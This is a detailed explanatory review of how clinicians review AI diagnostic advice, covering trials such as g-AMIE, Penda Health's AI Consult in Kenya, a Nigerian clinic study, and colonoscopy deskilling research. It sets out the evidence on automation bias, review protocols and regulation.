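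Clinicians must also be willing to act on a warning. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial of an AI that raised a red alert when it classified something in a clinician's notes as wrong or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the AI's output as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in about 92%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of the cases and partly in another 57.3%.

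### Reviewing the case later

An AI can also interview the patient on its own, with a physician reviewing the case afterward. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Google's AMIE built for this, called guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE). It questions the patient by text but must not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A second program checks each message for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note with a differential diagnosis and a management plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

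The physician can do this at any convenient time, whereas live supervision is harder to organize. Vedadi and colleagues mention a chatbot from the telehealth platform Alan that requires a general practitioner to rate every reply within 15 minutes.

In the trial, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. They went through each scenario three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers were not allowed to give advice. More experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing whether a person or the AI had done the interview.

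| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, according to an AI grader | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnoses | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

The human interviewers were at a disadvantage, because physicians in particular aren't used to taking a history without discussing what might be wrong. The last row is more relevant to review. Independent physicians compared the notes before and after editing and judged that the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's differential diagnosis in about four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13.

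This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a reviewer has more chances to worsen a good draft than to improve it. But some of the 13 may reflect how the notes were written more than the quality of the medical decisions. The reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for example by deleting the reasons for the differential diagnosis, and the raters may have preferred the fuller version. Reviewers also made useful changes, often adding an urgent test or referral and consistently correcting details that g-AMIE had fabricated or recalled incorrectly.

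In one such mistake, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then cited the absence of that pain as evidence against an inflamed gallbladder. The note would seem consistent to a physician who read nothing else, but a physician who also read the transcript could see that the patient had mentioned the pain.

Reviewing g-AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. The saving is approximate because the two times come from separate studies. The reviewers found the work demanding, and some wanted an easier way to contact the patient. Independent raters approved of the reviewers' decisions in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios. When they disapproved, they usually thought the reviewers should have edited the notes differently.

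Delayed review also suits only patients who can wait. If the woman with chest pain described her symptoms to such a system in the evening, a review the next morning could be too late. The system would need a rule that sends her to emergency care at once, as an exception to its ban on individual advice.

#### Evidence from patients

Clinics already use similar arrangements, but it is hard to tell from their records how well physicians review the AI's diagnoses. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* cites a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits. Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2% of the visits and the AI's first entry in 60.9%. They had access to the list when they chose, so these figures measure agreement with the AI rather than accuracy, and careless review could produce the same figures.

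*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, looked for copying more directly. Some patients used a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist, and the researchers tested whether a classification program could distinguish those specialists' notes from the notes of specialists without PreA. The program did little better than guessing, so the specialists don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments, but the result would be the same if they had ignored them. In the Boston clinic, some clinicians never had a chance to read AMIE's summary before the visit.

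### What the law asks of the reviewer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as a tendency they must be able to remain aware of. Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

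These duties don't apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already regulated by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A tool's intended purpose affects whether it counts as a medical device, so a general chatbot that a physician consults may not be covered.

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly or analyzes medical images. In guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises developers to explain in plain language what information the software needs,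 how it reaches its recommendations and what evidence supports them, and to point out when important patient information is missing. The FDA doubts that professionals have time to review the basis for a recommendation when a decision is urgent.

Both sets of rules require that a reviewer be able to catch errors, but neither sets a minimum share that reviewers must catch, so a clinic that complies with the law still has to find out whether its own review works. The participants in the heart-sound experiment knew the AI's tested accuracy and were free to overrule it, yet many still accepted its wrong answers. A short reason beside each diagnosis may help a developer meet the FDA's condition, but the radiologists who received reasons in that format followed wrong advice most often.

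### A protocol for reviewing an AI list

The steps in the table follow the order of a visit, except for the last, which is a job for the clinic. No study has tested them together.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Give the AI the findings but not the suspected diagnosis | Indirect: in 58 cases, an AI that had seen the physician's answers repeated them far more often |
| Write down a leading diagnosis and the dangerous conditions to rule out before reading the AI's answer | Mixed: no gain in accuracy with heart sounds, but the clinic needs this record to count switches |
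| Ask for step-by-step reasoning as well as a list | One randomized experiment with radiologists and an older model |
| Compare the cited findings with the record or transcript, and look for missing dangerous conditions | Studies of common AI errors, but no trial of the checks |
| Have other models rate the advice, and show a warning if they doubt it | One randomized trial with planted errors |
| If the physician and the AI disagree, choose a question or test that separates the two diagnoses | The logic of Bayes' rule, but no trial in this setting |
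| Edit the AI's plan only for a stated reason, then reread all of it | Indirect: edits seldom improved g-AMIE's diagnoses, and corrected AI plans often contained new problems |
| Test reviewers with planted errors, and monitor the AI's accuracy centrally | Physicians missed a steep decline in an AI's accuracy, but no trial has tested the remedy |

For the woman with chest pain, the physician might write down "pulmonary embolism" and "rule out aortic dissection," then give the AI her symptoms and history without either diagnosis. Suppose the AI puts pneumonia first and cites a fever. The chart shows a normal temperature, so the physician disregards that argument. They still disagree, so the physician examines the woman's legs, calculates the Geneva score and orders a D-dimer. If the AI had put embolism first, its agreement would have supported that diagnosis, because it hadn't seen the physician's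 answer.

Few physicians will have time for every step with every patient. AHRQ, a US agency for healthcare research, notes that automation bias is a particular problem under time pressure or a high workload. A long procedure could therefore miss the errors it is meant to catch if physicians rush through it. Leaving out the suspected diagnosis takes no extra time, and writing it down takes a few seconds. The slower checks make most sense when a dangerous condition is possible or when the physician is about to drop their own diagnosis for the AI's.

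The last step is the only one that shows a clinic how good its reviewers are. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, advises organizations to plant known errors among the cases, record what share of them reviewers find, and decide in advance when the AI has to hand a case to a person. In a clinic, planting errors in practice cases is safer than planting them in real patients' records. Schlicker and colleagues add that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to notice when a system is getting worse, because they can follow its results across many patients.

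Like the count of overrides, this test needs many cases. If reviewers catch 13 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 43% to 82%. If they catch 65 of 100, it is about 55% to 74%. The practice cases should also include plenty of correct advice, so that reviewers can't get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

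## Whether clinician review of AI advice improves care

Even if a clinic's reviewers catch most planted errors, its patients may not be better off. Most trials compare physicians' scores on written cases with and without an AI, so they can't show whether patients benefit. Two studies in Kenya and Nigeria instead tested AI advice during real clinic visits.

### Trials with written cases

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All could use their normal resources, such as Google and UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. The vignettes came from the 105 cases that researchers had used to test DXplain and Quick Medical Reference. The cases were unpublished, so they should not have been in GPT-4's training data.

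Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnosis. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and the researchers estimated that it scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians working without it.

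*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, and that the trial did not test any of its researchers' explanations for the result. The researchers had refined their prompts, but the physicians may have written poor ones. The physicians may also have held on to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. Few had much practice with LLMs, and 29 of the 50 used them less than once a month, if at all.

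Ihsan Qazi's group in Pakistan, which also ran the trials with planted errors, tested physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes, and half could use GPT-4o. Among the 58 who finished, the average score was 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. The physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, and Qazi told LUMS, his university, that these cases involved warning signs or circumstances that the AI seemed to have missed.

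A trial in Germany and Norway tested Prof. Valmed, an LLM tool certified in Europe for medical use since March 2025. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, each tried to diagnose three patients from published case reports. One was a 61-year-old man with ringing in his ears, worsening hearing, joint pain, blurred vision and red eyes. He had Cogan syndrome, a rare disease that inflames the eyes and inner ears. The comparison group could use any resource except LLMs, according to the trial's registration, Veeva's *evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*.

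Physicians with Prof. Valmed averaged 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 seconds for those without it, but they were no more accurate.

| Trial | Measure | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, GPT-4 | Median reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Pakistan, GPT-4o | Average reasoning score | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| Germany and Norway, Prof. Valmed | First diagnosis correct | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

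#### Why the results differ

A physician can gain little from an AI that is no better than the resources already available. Prof. Valmed alone was about as accurate as the physicians without it, so following all of its advice would not have raised their accuracy. In Pakistan, GPT-4o scored about 39 points higher than the physicians without it, compared with a 16-point gap in the US trial, so the physicians in Pakistan had far more room to improve.

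Physicians also gained different shares of the AI's lead, so the size of the lead doesn't fully explain the results. In Pakistan, they gained about 70% of it (27.5 of 39 points), but in the first US trial they gained only about an eighth (2 of 16). The comparison is rough because the trials used different models and participants. In the later US trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians gained 7 to 10 points of a 12-point lead. GPT-4 received its instructions in advance in that trial, which fits the idea that poor prompting limited physicians' gains in the first US trial.

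Training may have helped in Pakistan, but everyone in the trial took the course, so the trial can't separate the effect of training from that of access to the AI. The trained physicians may just have been more willing to accept GPT-4o's advice, which raises scores when the advice is right. In the same research group's trial with planted errors, trained physicians scored 14 points lower when half of the advice was wrong.

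In the Prof. Valmed trial, physicians in the AI group were right 22% of the time before they opened the tool and 33% afterward. Physicians who looked things up in other ways did just as well, so without that second group the tool would have appeared to have a large benefit. The AI group's average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, which widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from 17 points to 24. The tool saved nearly two minutes per case, which is useful, but a physician who is more confident in a wrong diagnosis may stop looking sooner. The trial also used only three cases, so a single disease that the tool handles badly could change its score by a third.

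Across many such studies, the average benefit is small. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, by Feuerriegel and colleagues, combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) summarizes an update that included 42 studies and found an improvement of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27). If scores follow a bell curve, an average physician with an LLM would do better than about 59% of physicians without one. An improvement of 0.22 standard deviations is about 3.6 points, given the spread of scores that Goh and colleagues assumed when they planned their trial. Their trial could easily have missed a benefit of that size.

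Having clinicians review the AI's work also doesn't reliably improve on the AI alone. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians working with an AI did not always do better than the AI alone in studies that compared the two.

### The Kenyan trial

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Its tool, AI Consult, reads the officer's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Kim describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow box appeared with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart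 defect.

A single case like this can't show how often the tool helps, so *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* compared 52 clinical officers who had AI Consult with 51 who didn't, in 16 clinics between April and July 2025. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o. The researchers randomized officers rather than patients, because an officer who had seen the AI's advice for one patient might use it for the next.

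The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had the AI phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two Kenyan family physicians independently judged each reported problem without knowing whether the officer had the AI.

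Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, however, the odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither difference was statistically significant.

#### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

The two groups of patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, for example because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients there may have more failures even if the AI helps.

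A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how this works. The AI prevents a quarter of the failures in each clinic.

| | Patients without AI | Failures | Patients with AI | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3,000 | 30 (1.0%) | 2,000 | 15 (0.75%) |
| Clinic with sicker patients | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) | 2,000 | 75 (3.75%) |
| Both together | 4,000 | 80 (2.0%) | 4,000 | 90 (2.25%) |

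The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because half of its patients come from the clinic where failures are more common, compared with a quarter of the other group's. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Kenyan researchers' adjustment mostly avoids it by comparing patients within the same clinic, and it also accounts for differences between officers.

Something like this probably happened in Kenya, and the adjusted figure is the better estimate of the AI's effect, though its interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that Kim reports comes from the adjusted odds ratio. It doesn't mean that the clinics counted fewer failures among patients whose officers had the AI.

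The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Their adjusted estimate was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Only 14 patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or went to hospital, which is far too few to tell whether the tool prevents or causes rare serious harm. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Kim that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

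#### Better notes and plans

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians also rated the written records of 2,000 visits. Officers with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, and similar odds for their treatment plan and the completeness of their notes. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

The improvement in the records was much clearer than any improvement in patients' health. One possible reason is that most primary care patients recover whether or not the plan is ideal. Another is that officers could copy parts of the AI's suggestions into their notes, so a better record didn't always mean that they had examined or treated the patient differently. The trial's more specific measures give some support to the second explanation. Correct antibiotic use in patients with a fever didn't differ significantly between the groups, nor did new diagnoses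 of high blood pressure or malnutrition. However, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the LLM.

The panel's review of 1,000 red alerts is the most direct evidence of how well the officers reviewed the AI's advice. The panel approved of the AI's output in 918 cases and considered it unsafe or inappropriate in 42, but it judged the officer's decision to follow or not follow the advice unjustified in 716 (71.6%).

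Accepting bad advice can explain at most 82 of the unjustified decisions, because the panel rated only 82 outputs neutral or worse. At least 634 others concerned advice that the panel considered sound, and in most of these the officer had presumably followed the advice only in part or not at all. Some officers may have had a reason that wasn't in the record, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. Still, the main weakness of the review in Kenya seems to have been that officers didn't use good advice, rather than automation bias.

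#### The earlier study of AI Consult

Penda had already seen officers disregard valid alerts. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the tool's rollout across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics from January to April 2025, just before the trial. The study was a quality improvement project rather than a formal randomized trial, although Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Penda and OpenAI ran the study together, and OpenAI paid for it.

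In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in only a slightly smaller share of visits than clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues and showed clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'. The rate fell substantially. Physicians who reviewed 5,666 of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients said they felt no better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

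Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of AI-group visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Many of the same clinicians probably took part in the later trial, and some in its comparison group may have used AI Consult only weeks earlier. If they kept applying what they had learned, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

### The Nigerian study

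The Kenyan panel had to judge each visit from the officer's notes. If the officer didn't record that the 58-year-old woman with chest pain had a swollen leg, a reviewer could find a plan to treat pneumonia reasonable even though a physician who examined her might disagree.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had physicians see the same patients. The study covered 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano between January and May 2025, and each visit followed the same steps:

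1. A community health worker with a three-year diploma interviewed and examined the patient, then wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions.
2. An LLM commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it.
3. A physician at the clinic examined the patient independently, made a separate plan and treated the patient. Neither of the health worker's plans affected the patient's care.
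4. Research staff offered patients with relevant symptoms laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia, if the physician hadn't already ordered them.
5. The physician compared the health worker's two plans without being told which one came after the AI's comments.

The health workers changed prescriptions in 54% of visits, diagnoses in 41% and tests in 33%. They said the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. They reported an AI error in only 0.5%, perhaps partly because they had to explain each one.

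The physicians who had examined the patients saw much less improvement. They found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI's comments lowered this by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The share of plans with a missing medication fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. The AI's comments did not change how often a diagnosis was missing.

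#### Reviewers who had not met the patients

Academic physicians from Kano, who had more training than the clinic's physicians, reviewed the notes of 59 patients. They had the health worker's two plans, the clinic physician's note and all test results, but had never met the patients. The table compares their ratings with the clinic physicians' ratings for the same patients.

| | Academic reviewers | Physicians who examined the patient |
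|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Revised plans with an error | 48% | 90% |
| Original plans that risked long-term harm | 20% | 47% |
| Revised plans that risked long-term harm | 12% | 41% |
| Original plan judged less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Revised plan judged less harmful | 38% | 34% |

The academic reviewers clearly preferred the revised plans, while the clinic's physicians had no clear preference. Both groups saw a similar improvement in long-term harm, but only the academic reviewers' result was statistically significant. The 59 patients were also atypical because the researchers had chosen cases in which the clinic's physician considered the original plan very harmful or saw a large change between the two plans.

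Abaluck and colleagues found that much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The AI's comments led health workers to plan more care for these patients, and the academic reviewers expected larger health gains from that care than the clinic's physicians did. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better. The clinic's physicians may have known that a patient had come in for something else, or doubted that the patient would keep taking the pills. The study can't show who was right, but it shows that a good rating based on notes alone doesn't establish that care has improved.

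#### What the laboratory tests showed

Laboratory results provide a way to check the plans without relying on anyone's opinion of them. The table shows how many patients had a positive test and how many each plan would have tested.

| Condition | Patients with a positive test | Tested under the original plan | Tested under the revised plan | Tested by the clinic's physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
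| Malaria | 2.6% | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% |
| Urinary tract infection | 4.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Anemia | 10.9% | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% |

Malaria was rare because the study took place in the dry season, so cutting some malaria tests was sensible. The revised plans dropped 30 tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that case, the AI had told the health worker to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug.

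Only one of the 27 extra anemia tests was positive, as was one of the 15 extra tests for urinary infection. Testing every eligible patient with symptoms would have found anemia in about 11%, so the AI's comments did not seem to direct anemia tests to the right patients, although 27 tests are too few to be sure. The extra urinary tests may still be worthwhile because each cost only about 50 cents. The revised plans did not match treatment to the test results any better than the original plans.

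The clinic's physicians ordered far fewer tests than the health workers, but they failed to test most of the patients who turned out to have anemia or a urinary infection. A plan that differs from the physicians' is therefore not always worse.

### How well clinicians filtered the advice

Clinician review filters AI advice only if clinicians accept good advice more readily than bad advice. To measure this, Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify each of the AI's recommendations. The AI suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Of these changes, about 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had an unclear effect.

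The health workers followed 34% of the suggested changes. Of the changes they followed, 58% brought the plan closer to the physician's, only slightly more than the 53% expected if they had chosen at random.

| Kind of recommendation | Followed when it brought the plan closer to the physician's | Followed when it moved the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
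| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

The health workers had some ability to tell good advice from bad on prescriptions and on what to tell the patient, but almost none on tests. The overall rates are close partly because they also cover suggestions about the history and examination, which the health workers seldom followed, helpful or not. On average, they made 0.74 changes per patient that brought the plan closer to the physician's and 0.44 that moved it further away. If they had followed every helpful suggestion and no others, they would have made 1.98 helpful changes per patient.

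Missing information explains only part of the LLM's poor advice. When the researchers gave the LLM the physician's record of the patient's symptoms and examination instead of the health worker's, its suggestions about tests improved. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

In Kenya, the panel read the notes and approved of the AI's advice in 92% of red alerts, which are only for serious problems. In Nigeria, researchers compared every change the AI suggested with the plan of a physician who had examined the patient, and by their measure 53% were helpful. Because the methods differed, the higher figure may not mean that the advice was better in Kenya. A clinic that wants to know whether its own AI gives good advice could have a second clinician examine a sample of patients, since reading the notes alone may give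 too favorable an answer.

The reviewers also failed in different ways. Kenyan officers often left sound advice unused, and Penda's experience suggests that coaching and feedback can reduce this. If the Nigerian health workers had been encouraged to follow more of the advice, they would have made almost as many additional unhelpful changes as helpful ones. They first needed better advice or a better way to judge it.

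Neither study tested physicians as the reviewers. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians accepted 64% of the advice that would have corrected them and 35% of the advice that would have misled them. The gap was much narrower among the Nigerian health workers, who accepted 37% and 34%. Physicians may be better at telling good advice from bad, but the dermatology experiment used multiple-choice questions, which are easier to judge than an open-ended plan for a patient. In the Boston study of AMIE, physicians received AI-generated lists of diagnoses before real visits, but the study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether their patients did better.

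Both clinic studies also used models available in early 2025, and a current model would probably give fewer unhelpful recommendations. But even if every recommendation in Nigeria had been helpful, health workers following them at the same rate would still have ignored nearly two-thirds of them.

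## Whether physicians lose diagnostic skill by using AI

The clinicians at Penda Health seemed to learn from their AI tool, since fewer of their visits began with a red alert as the months passed. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), however, reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Few researchers have tested clinicians with the AI switched off, which is necessary to find out whether they are right.

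### Losing a skill, never learning it, and learning the AI's errors

Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes three effects from a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*:

- Deskilling is the loss of an ability that the physician once had.
- Never-skilling is the failure to acquire the ability at all, because the AI did the work from the start.
- Mis-skilling is adopting the AI's errors. If an AI keeps ranking pneumonia above a clot in patients like the 58-year-old woman with chest pain, a trainee may learn to do the same.

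All three weaken review, because a physician recognizes a wrong list mainly by having a better idea of what should be on it. The table assumes that the AI is wrong in 150 of 1,000 cases, and its other numbers are also assumed. The last column shows how many of those 150 cases the physician would have diagnosed correctly alone, which are the errors the physician has the best chance of catching.

| Physician | Accuracy without AI | Right when the AI is wrong |
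|---|---|---|
| Fully skilled, with errors unrelated to the AI's | 70% | 105 of 150 |
| Lost the skill or never learned it | 50% | 75 of 150 |
| Has learned the AI's errors | 70% | 50 of 150 |

The physician in the last row is the worst reviewer of the three, but an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal this because the problem shows up only in cases that the AI gets wrong.

Never-skilling may be the hardest to reverse. Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon, argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason might relearn it, while one who never learned might not be able to, IT之家 reports. In their example, trainees once struggled to list the possible diagnoses and learned from the ones they missed. Now they can ask OpenEvidence, a chatbot for clinicians, and get a nearly perfect list without the struggle or embarrassment.

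Trainees who skip this step may also fail to learn when an AI needs checking, according to researchers whose work Cottingham (2026) describes. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) found that the medical students with the weakest diagnostic accuracy benefited most from AI, but students did not seem able to tell when its influence was helpful and when it was harmful.

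### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large intestine with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

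Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the centers used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

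| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

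The 25.3% detection rate with AI is harder to explain. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If AI had worked that well in Poland and nothing else had changed, the rate would have been about 36%. Perhaps the doctors had become less attentive even when the AI was on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The researchers also suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit, because doctors who had grown used to it did worse without it in the comparison group.

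#### Objections and replies

The study was observational, and other things besides the use of AI changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, so the centers had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting the intestine. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Statistical adjustment can account for age and sex, but not for differences that nobody recorded.

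About two-thirds of the overall decline came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' rate fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Some of the women's drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But regression to the mean doesn't easily explain why detection fell at all four centers.

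*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues against a real loss of skill on the grounds that the number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall. But doctors found only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to rule out a moderate decline, and a less attentive doctor might still notice these larger growths.

The journal later published letters about the study. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation." They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practice that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing hidden areas of the intestine. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov were more worried. They cited an experiment in which doctors' eyes traveled a shorter distance over the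 image when they had AI, as if they were looking for the AI's marks instead of growths.

The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that better trials must determine whether the effect is real. That seems right, because the study is a good reason to look for deskilling but weak evidence of how much deskilling AI causes.

#### Later studies

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

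| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The apparent gain among the less experienced doctors nearly disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctors did the examinations, because three doctors with low detection rates did few examinations in the last phase. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

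Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. And the Norwegian measure excludes the smallest polyps, which an inattentive doctor seems most likely to miss.

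Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently, but the study included only six doctors.

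Spotting a growth during a colonoscopy mainly takes visual attention, while building a differential diagnosis takes other skills. A physician facing the woman with chest pain has to decide what to ask, remember diseases that nobody has mentioned, and weigh conflicting findings. Those skills might fade faster or more slowly than attention to a screen, and the colonoscopy studies can't show which. *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after using AI. Nobody has yet shown that physicians who use AI lists get worse at making their own.

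### Students who learn with AI

The closest test of diagnostic skill involved students rather than physicians. Bihorac describes a 2026 preprint by Fan and colleagues on fourth-year medical students in China. At the start, some students could ask an AI for the diagnosis, others had an AI that only questioned them about their thinking, and the rest worked without AI. A week after the tools were withdrawn, the students tried to diagnose one difficult case:

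- 24.6% of those who had started with only the reasoning prompts got it right.
- 14.4% of those who could ask for answers from the start did.
- 9% of those without AI did.

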